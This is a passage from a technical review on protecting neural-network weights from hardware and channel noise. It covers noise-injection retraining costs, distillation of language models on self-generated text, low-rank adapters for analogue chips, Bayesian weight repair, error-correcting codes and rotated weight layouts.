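Both groups varied only the strength of the noise. A change in the kind of noise may be harder to handle, because networks adapt to different kinds in different ways. When Klein and colleagues multiplied the activations of one layer by random factors during training, some networks learned to encode information in whether an activation was near zero, so its exact size hardly mattered. Some layers then tolerated very strong multiplicative noise. This adaptation depends on batch normalisation, which hinders the weight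 growth that protects against additive noise. A network trained with one kind of noise may therefore have little protection against the other.

On a real chip, even a temperature change alters more than the noise strength. Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, tested random-strength training on BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip that multiplies by accumulating electrical charge. They warmed the chip from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun over six minutes, then let it cool for ten. Using random multiplications, they distinguished errors that varied between runs from systematic errors that recurred at the same output.

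As the chip warmed up, its signals and random noise both weakened, and the ratio between them worsened only slightly. Most of the additional error was systematic, with each output shifting up or down by a different amount. Injected noise with an average of zero simulates neither these shifts nor drift.

Summ and colleagues then trained a small three-layer network on a ten-class speech task. Training with noise of either fixed or random strength made the network considerably more robust than training for rounding alone. Random strength helped modestly more than fixed strength, mainly when the chip was much hotter or colder than its calibration temperature.

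Fine-tuning generally worked better when the chip itself performed the forward passes. Summ and colleagues did all of this fine-tuning at about 40 °C, but with settings from calibrations at 40, 60 or 80 °C. The network fine-tuned with the 60 °C settings was very robust over the whole temperature range when the chip later ran with the 80 °C settings. Above the calibration temperature, however, the accuracy of networks fine-tuned this way fell quickly.

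All these measurements come from one chip. Its systematic errors changed very predictably with temperature, so Summ and colleagues suggest including them in the training simulation, although this would require calibrating every chip individually.

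## What retraining costs and what it requires

Noise-injection training only helps people who can retrain the network. They need the weights in a form that training can change, data similar to what the network will process in use, and enough computing power to go through that data, often many times. They also need an estimate of the deployment noise to decide what noise to inject. Finally, they need time before deployment, because a base station that detects a poor channel only when a car arrives can't start a training run then.

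### A formula for the cost

If engineers train a separate network for each noise level, the total cost is

cost = (noise levels) × (models) × (cost of one run) + storage

where storage is the number of noise levels times the number of models times the size of one network.

The small VGG16 in the AirNet experiments takes little computing time to train. Jankowski and colleagues trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, then for another 30 at a lower learning rate, so one run processes 3 million images. They don't report the computing time, but a modern graphics processor (GPU) would probably take about ten minutes. They repeated the 60 epochs after every pruning step, so a network pruned in five steps needs six runs, or about an hour at that speed.

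A base station that serves 100 tasks, with a separate network for each of ten SNRs, would need 1,000 networks. Training them would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Pruned to 1.2 million weights of 32 bits each, one network occupies 4.8 MB and all 1,000 occupy 4.8 GB. On these assumptions the whole collection would fit on a memory card, although Jankowski and colleagues consider it impractical to store a network for every SNR. Storage would become a problem only with far more tasks or much larger networks.

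Retraining a language model takes far more compute. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues retrained Phi-3-mini on 20 billion tokens at one noise level, using 96 V100 GPUs for about 230 hours, or roughly 22,000 GPU-hours.

| | Small VGG16, with five pruning steps | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Data for one run | 3 million images | 20 billion tokens |
| Training one network | about 1 GPU-hour | 22,080 GPU-hours |
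| Training for ten noise levels | about 10 GPU-hours | 220,800 GPU-hours |
| Storing ten networks | 48 MB | 76 GB |

Training Llama-3.2-1B took about 90 hours on 96 GPUs, or 8,640 GPU-hours. Training the larger Phi-3-mini for ten noise levels would occupy the same GPUs for more than three months. Storage requirements are minor by comparison.

The V100 dates from 2017, and its small memory made training inefficient. Büchel and colleagues report that 8 of the newer A100 GPUs train Phi-3-mini as fast as 48 V100s. If training time is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, one run would take about 460 hours on 8 A100s, or 3,680 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $7,400. A company could easily afford that, though a small research group might not. A model 100 times larger would cost roughly 100 times as much if it needed the same number of tokens.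 Every new version of the model would need another run.

Simulating the chip during retraining adds computation. Injecting noise and rounding inputs and outputs makes the calculations in the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, about three times slower. Training also converges more slowly with noise and output rounding, so it needs more steps.

### Retraining a language model on its own text

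The original training data of a language model is often secret, so Büchel and colleagues had each model generate its own training text. The program starts with only the marker that opens a text, then picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, up to 4,096 tokens. LLM-QAT, an earlier method for training models to tolerate rounding, used the same idea with only 100 million tokens.

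Some of the generated texts fell into endless repetition. Removing the 20% of texts with the lowest probability raised accuracy by 0.45 points, but Büchel and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify slower data generation.

They then trained a noisy copy of the model by distillation, teaching it to match the clean original's predictions. Ordinary training would instead teach the copy to predict the actual next token, which would pull it towards the style and content of the new text. In a test on 1 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, Phi-3-mini averaged 67.0% with distillation and 58.9% without it, both measured without weight noise.

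The source of the text mattered much less. With distillation and 1 billion tokens, self-generated text averaged 67.4% and FineWeb averaged 66.8%. Someone without the resources to generate billions of tokens could therefore use public text such as FineWeb and lose little.

The injected noise had a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in each channel for Phi-3-mini and 3% for Llama-3.2-1B. Training also included weight clipping and 8-bit rounding of inputs and outputs.

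The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks for different amounts of training text. The noise simulates the programming noise of the 64-core phase-change chip.

| Training tokens | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, with noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7% | 63.7% | 42.4% | 38.7% |
| 10 billion | 67.9% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 40.5% |
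| 20 billion | 68.7% | 66.3% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| 40 billion | not tested | not tested | 42.9% | 40.7% |

Most of the gain came from the first 10 billion tokens. Doubling the training to 20 billion added only about 0.4 points under noise for either model, so a developer with a limited budget could stop at 10 billion and halve the computing time. At 40 billion tokens, Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly more at mathematics but got worse at BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and its average score fell. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of the text originally used to train these models.

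The final models compare with the originals as follows.

| Model and test | Original, no noise | Original, with noise | Retrained, no noise | Retrained, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | 36.3% | 30.8% |

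On average, retraining recovered slightly more than half of the accuracy that each of the two models lost to noise. The comparison puts the retrained models at a disadvantage, because their inputs and outputs were rounded to 8 bits while the originals' were kept at full precision. On school mathematics, retraining and rounding together lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score by more than nine points before any noise was added. With noise, the retrained model recovered only about a third of the accuracy that the original had lost.

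Retraining also made the results more consistent. Over ten simulated programmings of the chip, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score fell from 8.1 points to 1.0. Without retraining, some of a manufacturer's chips would be much worse at mathematics than others.

The injected noise accounts for only a small part of the improvement from retraining. In a comparison using 10 billion tokens, Phi-3-mini averaged 62.9% under noise without retraining, 65.4% after retraining with clipping, and 66.0% after retraining with both clipping and injected noise. On GSM8K, the injected noise contributed more, about two points.

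The benefit of retraining also depends on how the chip divides up the weights. Real chips split a large weight matrix across many small grids of cells, each of which can have its own scale, so one large weight affects fewer others. When Büchel and colleagues simulated grids of 512 by 512 cells, the original Phi-3-mini's average under noise rose to 64.7%, while the retrained model's barely changed, at 66.2%. Retraining therefore added only about 1.6 points on average, though it added 5.6 on GSM8K. Whether that justifies thousands of GPU-hours depends on what the model is for.

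One retraining run can serve more than one kind of hardware. The retrained Phi-3-mini averaged 66.6% when its weights were rounded to 4 bits for a digital chip, without further training. This was better than LLM-QAT's 65.6% but below the 67.6% that SpinQuant reached when it could adjust its input range for every token.

A developer can also use extra computing power when running the model. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the retrained Llama-3.2-1B answered 14.7% correctly under noise with one attempt per problem. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 256 attempts, accuracy rose to 39.1%, and the gap to the original model without weight noise shrank from 11.1 to 7.5 points. For Phi-3-mini, extra attempts narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points.

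### When to inject the noise

Many older language models have a general training stage followed by fine-tuning for a single task. Engineers could save computing time by injecting noise only during fine-tuning, which uses much less data. Büchel and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a model for classifying and comparing texts.

Repeating part of the general training with simulated hardware errors used about 20% of the original number of tokens and took 35 hours on 8 V100s, or 280 GPU-hours. After fine-tuning, the model retrained this way averaged 85.2% over eight tasks under noise, compared with 83.3% for a version that was exposed to the simulated errors only during fine-tuning. The original model scored 86.0% without noise.

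The difference was largest on tasks with little data. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, with about 8,500 training examples, the prepared version scored 62.5 and the other 51.7. On a task with 364,000 examples, the two were almost equal. Developers can fine-tune the same prepared model for many tasks, so they don't have to repeat the extra preparation for each one.

### What self-generated data changes

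Part of the objection that Shao and colleagues raised in 2021 was the lack of training data. For language models, self-generated text largely solves this problem, because anyone with the weights can generate as much of it as their computing budget allows.

The developer still needs full access to the model's weights, because retraining calculates gradients through the whole model and updates it. A base station also has no spare cluster of 96 GPUs for retraining.

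Self-generation also depends on the kind of network. A language model's output can serve as its input, but an image classifier takes in images and produces labels, so it can't generate its own training set. The base stations that Shao and colleagues had in mind might well hold such networks. The FineWeb result suggests trying distillation on public images similar to the training data, but that result is for text, and suitable images may not exist for a network trained on the streets around one base station.

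### One noise level for many chips

Büchel and colleagues trained each model at a single noise level, because a model fitted to one chip's errors would not suit another chip. Training separately for every chip would also multiply the compute by the number of chips, to 22 million GPU-hours for 1,000 chips running Phi-3-mini.

They also kept the form of the noise simple. Larger weights have larger errors on the phase-change chip, so they tried adding a noise component proportional to each weight, but models trained with and without it both averaged 66.0% under the chip's noise. They suggest this is probably because small weights have the largest errors relative to their size and so need the most protection, while large weights are already robust enough.

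Under noise it had not been trained for, the retrained Phi-3-mini also outscored the LLM-QAT version, which was trained for rounding. Its lead was 15.9 points when the chip's noise was 1.5 times as strong, 20.6 points at twice the strength, and 7.1 points with noise modelled on resistive memory. These leads do not show that either model remains usable under strong noise.

Retraining with generic noise protected less well against drift. On Arc-C, a set of science questions, the retrained model's accuracy fell from 83.4% one minute after programming to 68.6% after a simulated year. The original model's accuracy fell further, from 82.4% to 58.9%.

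Training for one generic noise level reduces the number of noise levels in the formula to 1. Without this, retraining large models would be impractical, but the resulting network is less accurate than one trained for the exact conditions. AirNet's interpolated networks are a compromise, since two stored networks cover a whole range of noise levels.

### Training small adapters and leaving the main weights alone

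Full retraining needs a lot of memory as well as time. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* points out that the computer must store gradients and the optimiser's records for every weight it trains. In a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the weights take 16 GB and the gradients another 16 GB. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, which take 64 GB at 32 bits each. The total of 96 GB exceeds the memory of an 80 GB GPU before the model has processed any text.

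Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product corrects the output:

output = x·W + x·A·B

Here x is the layer's input. If W has 512 rows and 128 columns, it contains 65,536 weights. With a rank of 8, A is 512 by 8 and B is 8 by 128, so together they contain 5,120 weights, or about 8% as many.

Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, applied low-rank adapters to noisy chips and called the method AHWA-LoRA. An engineer writes the original weights to the analogue chip once and never changes them. Training runs on an ordinary computer with a digital copy of the model. Each forward pass adds fresh noise to the copy of W, and the gradient updates only A and B. The finished adapters run on small digital processors beside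 the analogue cells, so they have no analogue weight noise. Training uses only the statistics of the chip's noise, so nobody has to measure the exact errors in its cells.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on MobileBERT, a small language model with about 25 million weights. The adapters had 1.63 million trained weights, compared with 24.67 million in full hardware-aware training. The model had to find answers to questions in a passage and was scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Without hardware errors, it scored 90.0 after full training and 89.2 with adapters. On the simulated phase-change chip, the two methods scored almost equally.

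| Time after programming | F1, full hardware-aware training | F1, adapters only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| 1 day | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| 1 year | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| 10 years | 85.1 | 85.4 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the adapters are slightly ahead after ten years because the model stays closer to the flat minimum found in its original training. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to support that explanation by itself. The more useful result is that a few adapter weights can compensate for noise in all the others, at least in a model of this size.

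Although the adapters are small, using them cut GPU memory by only 13%, from 37.7 to 32.9 GB, because simulating the hardware takes up much of the memory for such a small model. The computation per step doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of trained weights either, since every example still has to pass forwards and backwards through all the fixed weights.

Adapters also reduce the number of weights needed when one chip has to perform many tasks. For eight text tasks, Li and colleagues used one set of analogue weights and eight sets of adapters, a total of 38.1 million weights, whereas eight fully retrained models would need about 168 million. To switch tasks, the chip loads a different set of adapters and leaves its analogue cells unchanged.

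The average score for the eight tasks was 78.8 both in software and on the simulated chip just after programming, but the match is misleading because some individual scores changed a lot. One task fell from 66.2 to 52.9, barely better than guessing between two answers, while another rose from 70.2 to 86.9. Noise is unlikely to improve a score by 17 points, so the two figures for that task probably use different measures.

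Engineers can also update adapters when the hardware changes. Reducing the signal converters from 8 to 6 bits lowered MobileBERT's F1 to 60.8 after ten simulated years of drift. Training new adapters for the 6-bit converters raised it to 74.2 without rewriting any analogue cells.

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the adapters had about 0.5% as many weights as the model, and training fitted on a single 80 GB GPU. The simulated weight noise was 6.7%, much stronger than the noise Büchel and colleagues injected. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 75.2% without noise, 39.8% with noise and no adapters, and 59.7% with noise and adapters. The adapters recovered about 56% of the lost accuracy, which remained 15.5 points below the noise-free result. The simulation also left out the signal converters.

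Training took 6,470 steps, each using eight texts of at most 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most 106 million tokens. This is less than 1% of the 20 billion used for Phi-3-mini, so much of the saving in computing time comes from using less text. The two results don't show which method is better with the same amount of training, because the models, noise levels and benchmarks differ.

Li and colleagues also trained adapters for GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They lowered the noise to 3% because at 6.7% nearly all the model's early answers were bad, so the rewards would have differed little between answers. Accuracy under noise rose from 38.0% to 70.7%. But the same training without noise raised accuracy from 67.6% to 85.1%, so roughly half of the 33-point gain probably came from the model getting better at the task.

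The adapters add computation whenever the network runs. In the best case, a layer took 4% longer with adapters than without. A large layer with the fastest analogue cells took 2.7 times as long, because the digital processors couldn't keep up. Faster analogue hardware leaves less time to run the adapters without delaying the layer.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* avoids the separate digital path by running most of the adapter computation on analogue cells too, which exposes the adapters to hardware errors. In simulations with Llama-3-8B and adapters trained with the AdamW optimiser, noisy 7-bit inputs reduced F1 on a question-answering test from 48.5 to 31.5. Rescaling the inputs to the fixed weights, and sending the eight largest input channels to the adapters through a protected path, raised F1 to 43.9. The simulations placed only part of the model's first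 six blocks on analogue cells, and they tested noisy inputs and coarse weight updates more than deployment noise in the main weights.

### Who still cannot retrain

The laboratory that trained a network has everything it needs to retrain it, and noise injection adds little effort if planned from the start. A company using a language model with openly available weights can also retrain it if it can pay for the GPUs. A group with a single large GPU can train adapters instead, provided that the chip that will run the network has digital processors for them.

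A base station that only stores other developers' finished networks cannot retrain them. Adapters would not solve this, because training them also requires suitable data and gradients through the whole network. The AirNet experiments, by contrast, assume that the server has a labelled dataset and can train on it.

A chip vendor may receive finished weights from a customer who won't share the data or allow changes to the model. Even with permission, retraining produces a different model that someone has to test again, including for safety. If the customer updates the model every month, the vendor has to repeat the retraining and the tests every month. Karfakis and Gupta call the cost of retraining and its need for data a serious barrier to analogue hardware, and propose changing how the weights are laid out on the chip instead.

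A user who receives the network over a radio link has the fewest options. A car that has just downloaded a network has only the noisy copy, no training data, and perhaps a few seconds before it needs the first output.

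## Estimating the clean weights from the noisy ones

A receiver that cannot retrain a network can still correct the weights before using them. Shao and colleagues treat this as statistical estimation of the original weights w from the received weights r = w + z. Their method applies one simple formula to every weight. It needs no gradients, but choosing the formula's two settings requires a few labelled examples.

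### Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian estimates

Using the received weights unchanged is already a form of estimation. Suppose a weight arrives as 0.5 over a noisy channel. Small errors are more common than large ones, so this result is most probable if the original weight was 0.5. That value is called the maximum-likelihood estimate, and according to Shao and colleagues, all earlier work on noisy weights had relied on it.

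Maximum likelihood ignores the fact that most weights in a trained network are close to zero. A received value of 0.5 is therefore more likely to be a smaller weight that the noise increased than a larger one that the noise reduced. A Bayesian estimate allows for this with a prior, a distribution of plausible weights before any measurement. Shao and colleagues use a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the network's own weights. The mean is usually tiny, so it is set to zero here. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability that the original weight was w is then

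−(r − w)²/(2σz²) − w²/(2σw²)

where σz² is the noise variance and σw² the variance of the weights. The first term penalises disagreement with the received value and the second penalises large weights. At the maximum, the slope is zero, so (r − w)/σz² = w/σw², which gives the estimate

ŵ = σw²/(σw² + σz²) · r

This is the most probable weight and also, because both distributions are Gaussian, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

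If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the weights and 0.1 for the noise, the variances are 0.04 and 0.01. The factor is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so a received 0.5 becomes 0.4. The average squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.008. The receiver can find both variances itself. It measures the noise variance while nobody is transmitting, then subtracts it from the variance of the received weights to get the variance of the clean weights.

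### Why the smallest error does not give the best network

Reducing the error in the weights can make a network much worse. At a WNR of −7 dB, the noise variance is five times the weight variance, so replacing every weight with zero would cut the average squared error to a fifth. The resulting network would do no better than chance, whereas Shao and colleagues' ResNet34 still classified 58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the noisy weights left unchanged.

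Shao and colleagues attribute the problem to the squared error, which counts errors in all weights equally. Large weights matter more for accuracy, but small ones are far more numerous and dominate the average. The researchers therefore multiply each squared error by exp(λw² + βw) before averaging. A positive λ gives more importance to errors in large weights of either sign, and a negative β does the same for errors in negative weights.

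These factors add λw² + βw to the logarithm above. The result is still a Gaussian curve, and its peak is the estimate that minimises the new average. Setting the slope to zero gives

(r − w)/σz² − w/σw² + 2λw + β = 0

and, with λ′ = 2σw²λ,

ŵ = σw²/(σw² + (1 − λ′)σz²) · (r + βσz²)

The formula shifts every received weight by the same amount, βσz², and then multiplies the result by the same scale. The table continues the example of a weight received as 0.5.

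| λ′ | Scale | Estimate with β = 0 | Estimate with β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.384 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.444 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.571 | 0.549 |

When β = 0, setting λ′ to 0 gives the Bayesian estimate. Setting λ′ to 1 cancels the prior exactly and gives the maximum likelihood estimate, and higher values enlarge the weights. The case for β is weaker. Shao and colleagues added it because it improved their results, not for theoretical reasons.

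### A case that can be solved exactly

Shao and colleagues showed that the received weights are not always the best choice by analysing a network with five weights whose output is the sum of wᵢ²·(xᵢ − 0.1)², with inputs xᵢ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weight variance is 2.25 and the noise variance is 1, a WNR of 3.5 dB. The best scaling multiplies the received weights by about 0.78, which reduces the expected squared error of the output by 58% compared with leaving them unscaled.

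Most of this gain comes from ordinary Bayesian shrinkage. Its scale of 0.69 gives a 52% reduction under the paper's error formula, so the extra importance given to large weights adds only about 6 percentage points. The best β is zero.

Shrinking the noisy weights helps here because the network squares them. Noise raises the average squared weight from 2.25 to 3.25, which makes the output too large on average, and scaling the weights down corrects this. An image classifier has no such simple bias, and its predictions depend only on the ranking of its outputs.

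### Results on trained networks

Shao and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the weights of four trained networks. Three classify CIFAR-10 images, and the fourth, BERT, classifies sentences as positive or negative. The researchers chose λ′ and β by grid search, keeping the combination with the highest accuracy on 100 labelled examples. The gains below are the largest reported. Each gain is how much lower the WNR can be for the same accuracy.

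| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at which the gain is measured | Gain, one setting for the whole network | Gain, separate settings per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 95.8% | 60% | 1 dB | 4.1 dB |
| ResNet18 | 95.4% | 60% | 0.8 dB | 3 dB |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 92.1% | 60% | 0.5 dB | 3.8 dB |
| BERT | 92.7% | 75% | 1.1 dB | not tested |

A gain of 1 dB means that the network tolerates 26% more noise variance. The best result, 4.1 dB, means that it tolerates about 2.6 times as much, roughly the same benefit as sending every weight two or three times and averaging the copies. Avoiding those repeat transmissions is useful on a slow link. But few people would use an image classifier that is right 60% of the time when the clean version reaches 95%, and the gain at 60% doesn't show how much the repair helps near full accuracy.

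Separate settings for each layer probably help because typical weight size differs between layers while the noise is equally strong everywhere. For example, with a noise standard deviation of 0.03, the Bayesian factor is 0.92 for a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.1 for a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.01.

### The shift does most of the work

The most striking result came from repairing ResNet34 as a whole at −7 dB, where the best combination of λ′ and β raised accuracy by 17.92 points, to 76.24%. Shao and colleagues found this combination by searching on the test images, so the figure is an upper limit. A search on only 10 labelled examples gave 72.06%, a gain of nearly 14 points.

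The settings behind these results have little to do with the Bayesian argument. The best combination was λ′ = 1.01 and β = −2.2. At this noise level, that λ′ gives a scale of about 1.05, which slightly enlarges the weights, whereas the Bayesian estimate would divide them by six. Searching on 10 examples gave λ′ = 1 and β = −2, which leaves the scale at exactly 1. The entire 14-point gain therefore came from subtracting one small constant from every weight.

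Shao and colleagues say only that real networks lack the symmetry that makes the best β zero in their theoretical cases. One plausible explanation is that ResNet's nonlinear function sets negative sums to zero, so most layers receive no negative inputs. Lowering all the weights then lowers the sum in every unit, which may counteract activations that the noise has made too large.

A small shift in every weight can have a large effect because it adds up across a unit's inputs, while independent errors partly cancel. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a β of −2.2 would lower each weight by about 0.0044, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. In a unit with 100 equal inputs, the total shift would be as large as the typical total error from the noise. Most units in ResNet34 have several hundred inputs or more.

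If this explanation is right, recalculating the stored normalisation statistics, as Joshi and colleagues did to correct for drift, might give much of the same benefit without labels. Shao and colleagues didn't test that.

### How far the repair can replace retraining

The repair improves the network only by making the errors in the weights less harmful. It cannot separate signal from noise in individual weights. If original weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both arrive as 0.5, they get the same estimate. The correlation between the received and original weights is about 0.41 at −7 dB, and no scale or shift changes it.

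A more flexible correction needs more data. *Efficient Noise Mitigation for Enhancing Inference Accuracy in DNNs on Mixed-Signal Accelerators* (2024) describes inserting a denoising block into a trained network and training the block to improve task accuracy. This approach assumes that the block runs without noise, and it brings back the need for training.

Shao and colleagues also kept the parameters of the normalisation layers free of noise. There are few of these parameters, so a sender could transmit them digitally or repeat them many times, but a receiver cannot do this without the sender's cooperation.

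The method also needs 10 to 100 labelled examples. That is far fewer than a training set contains, but a car that has just downloaded a network may have none. Trying 20 values of each of the two settings on 100 examples takes 40,000 forward passes, probably seconds on a GPU. Separate settings for 34 layers make 68 numbers to choose, far too many to try every combination. Shao and colleagues left BERT out of the layer-by-layer tests because the search was too hard.

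For a given network, accuracy depended on λ′ and β in a similar way at different noise levels, which suggests that one pair of values could work for all of them. If so, whoever trained the network could find good values by simulating the noise and send them with the weights. The receiver would then need neither labels nor a search.

The survey *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022) describes the Bayesian approach as a significant improvement for networks sent over wireless channels. Shao and colleagues' experiments support this, but they compared the repaired weights only with unrepaired ones. They rejected noise-injection training as impractical and did not compare its accuracy with that of their own method, so their results don't show whether the repair matches retraining. They also did not test the repair on a network already trained with noise, where it might help less.

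### Error-correcting codes

A sender can instead protect the weights before the noise reaches them. An error-correcting code adds check bits calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to find and reverse flipped bits. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) puts the usual overhead in non-volatile memory at 10 to 20%. As long as the number of errors stays within the code's limit, the receiver recovers the weights exactly and doesn't need to estimate them.

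Ordinary error-correcting codes protect every bit equally, which is wasteful for a neural network. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) proposed judging a code by how well the network performs rather than by how many bits are wrong. *Semantic Model Component Implementation for Model-driven Semantic Communications* (2024) argues instead that networks have so many redundant parameters that training should prepare them to absorb channel noise without added coding. This approach helps only if the sender can train the network.

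Zhou, Zeng and Huang (2026), in *Parametric-Sensitivity Aware Retransmission for Efficient AI Downloading*, applied unequal protection to digital downloads. Their sender splits the weights into packets, and the receiver asks for a packet again if it contains too many errors. They estimate the damage with the curvature formula, adapted to flipped bits:

expected rise in loss ≈ α · Σ (sensitivity of packet × its bit error rate)

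A packet's sensitivity is the sum of the curvatures of its weights, and α depends only on the number of bits per weight. The permitted error rate is inversely proportional to sensitivity. If the receiver accepts a bit error rate of 10% in one packet, it accepts only 0.1% in a packet 100 times as sensitive.

In simulations with LeNet-5 at an SNR of 0 dB, this method reached 95% accuracy with about 45% less delay than one standard retransmission scheme and 35% less than another. At 5 dB, with the least sensitive 20% of the weights removed, the savings fell to 17% and 8%. The comparison covers only digital methods, so it doesn't show whether a digital download can now beat AirNet on a poor link. The sender also needs the curvatures, which Zhou, Zeng and Huang suggest calculating at the end of training.

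### Hiding the check bits inside the weights

A network can store its own check bits in its weights. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, find the layers most sensitive to bit flips and protect only the highest-value bits of their weights, since flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by half its range, while flipping the lowest changes it by a single step. They store the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the network needs no extra memory or retraining.

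Ten image networks and ten language models with up to 13 billion weights stayed within about one percentage point of their clean accuracy with up to 12% of the bits flipped. Earlier codes of this kind could handle up to 6% of the bits being flipped.

These tests assume that errors occur only in the protected layers and not in the layers that hold the check bits. The stronger of the two codes protects 48 bits at a time and can correct 12 errors. When 12% of bits flip, those 48 bits contain about 6 errors on average. If the 88 check bits were also exposed, the average total would be about 16, more than the code can correct. The result is therefore convincing for faults in one region of memory, but not for a radio channel that affects every bit.

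Much smaller error rates can harm an unprotected model. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that flipping one bit in a critical position significantly lowers the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B. Its method stores a short label indicating the range each weight should fall in, and corrects only errors that move a weight out of its range. It uses the space that GPU memory already provides for error correction, and it preserved accuracy with up to one wrong bit in a million.

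### Protection for analogue values

Codes for bits do not work directly on analogue weights, because no correct bits remain to rebuild them from. Isik and colleagues therefore used a different kind of protection for phase-change storage:

- They store each weight's sign separately as a reliable bit, so small weights can't change sign and the magnitude can use twice as much of the cell's range.
- They enlarge small weights before writing them and shrink them again after reading, which also shrinks the error.
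- They write the few large weights, and those whose errors would most affect the network's output, to several cells and average the readings.

With about one analogue cell per weight, these steps raised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from chance accuracy to 95.0%, almost its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 68.8%, compared with 76.6% without noise. The method also needs three reliable bits per weight, which take another 1.5 cells at two bits per cell and bring the total to about 2.5. Storing 8-bit weights digitally takes four cells, so the method saves about 1.5 cells per weight, less than the analogue cell count alone suggests.

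Unlike Shao and colleagues' experiments, these also compare protection with noise-injection training. Training with Gaussian noise but no protection left both networks at chance accuracy. Adding this training to the full protection raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%. The injected noise did not imitate the memory's own errors, so training with better-matched noise might have helped more, but on this memory the protection clearly mattered most.

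In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) developed an error-correcting code for real numbers, which adjusts the trained weights slightly so that certain sums are exactly zero. If three weights of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2 must add up to zero and the second changes to −0.1, the sum becomes 0.4, so at least one weight must be wrong. With many overlapping sums, someone who has only the noisy weights can search for the smallest set of changes that would explain all the nonzero sums, then reverse those changes. On a small network for handwritten digits, the method coped with up to 210 wrong weights among the 200,704 in the first layer.

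The search relies on most weights being exactly right, so it fails when all of them are noisy. The receiver could move the noisy weights to the nearest values that satisfy the sums. But Lu and colleagues used 514 constraints for each group of 3,584 weights, so this would remove only about 14% of the noise variance, a gain of 0.7 dB. Research on analogue codes for crossbars, such as *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* (2026), also focuses on finding one or a few large errors. These codes can help with a defective cell but not with the small errors in all the other cells.

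A chip that multiplies inside its memory never reads the weights out, so a decoder cannot check them. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes arithmetic codes, which check the results instead. Suppose the chip stores weights of 3 and 5 as 21 and 35, seven times their values. With inputs of 2 and 1, the correct sum is 77, and dividing by 7 gives the answer, 11. If the chip returns 78, the remainder of 1 reveals an error, and a table gives the likely correction. An error of 8 would leave the same remainder, so this small code works only when errors are small.

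Shao and colleagues' repair avoids this difficulty. Multiplying every weight in a column by a scale and adding a shift has the same effect as multiplying the column's output by the scale and adding the shift times the sum of the inputs. Digital circuits beside the crossbar could make these changes to the output without reading or rewriting any cells.

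## Changing how a trained network is laid out on the chip

Anyone who has a network's weights can choose which numbers to store in the chip's cells. Many different sets of numbers give the same outputs on an ideal chip, as long as digital circuits beside the cells adjust the inputs and outputs to match. On a real chip, some of these sets cause much smaller errors than others. Karfakis and Gupta use this fact in a method that requires no retraining, and in simulation it comes close to the accuracy of hardware-aware training.

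Most of the room for improvement comes from the largest weights. In the earlier example, a single weight that grew to 2 quadrupled the noise on its whole channel. On the simulated chips here, all the weights in a grid of 512 by 512 cells share one scale, so one outlier can increase the noise on more than 260,000 other weights. The converters that read the grid's outputs also share one range. A separate range for each column would help, but it would need extra circuitry about as large as the converters.

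### Storing a rotated network

A layer has to compute Wx, where W is its table of weights and x the list of inputs. Karfakis and Gupta rewrite this as

Wx = R_outᵀ · (R_out · W · R_inᵀ) · R_in · (x − μ) + W·μ

Here μ is the average input, and R_in and R_out are rotations (a term that here includes reflections), which mix the entries of a vector without changing its length. The superscript ᵀ denotes the reverse rotation. Each rotation cancels with its reverse, leaving W(x − μ) + Wμ, which equals Wx.

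The chip stores the middle part, R_out · W · R_inᵀ, which is calculated once in advance. When the network runs, digital circuits subtract μ from the inputs and rotate them. The cells multiply the rotated inputs by the stored matrix, and digital circuits then rotate the results back and add the known term Wμ.

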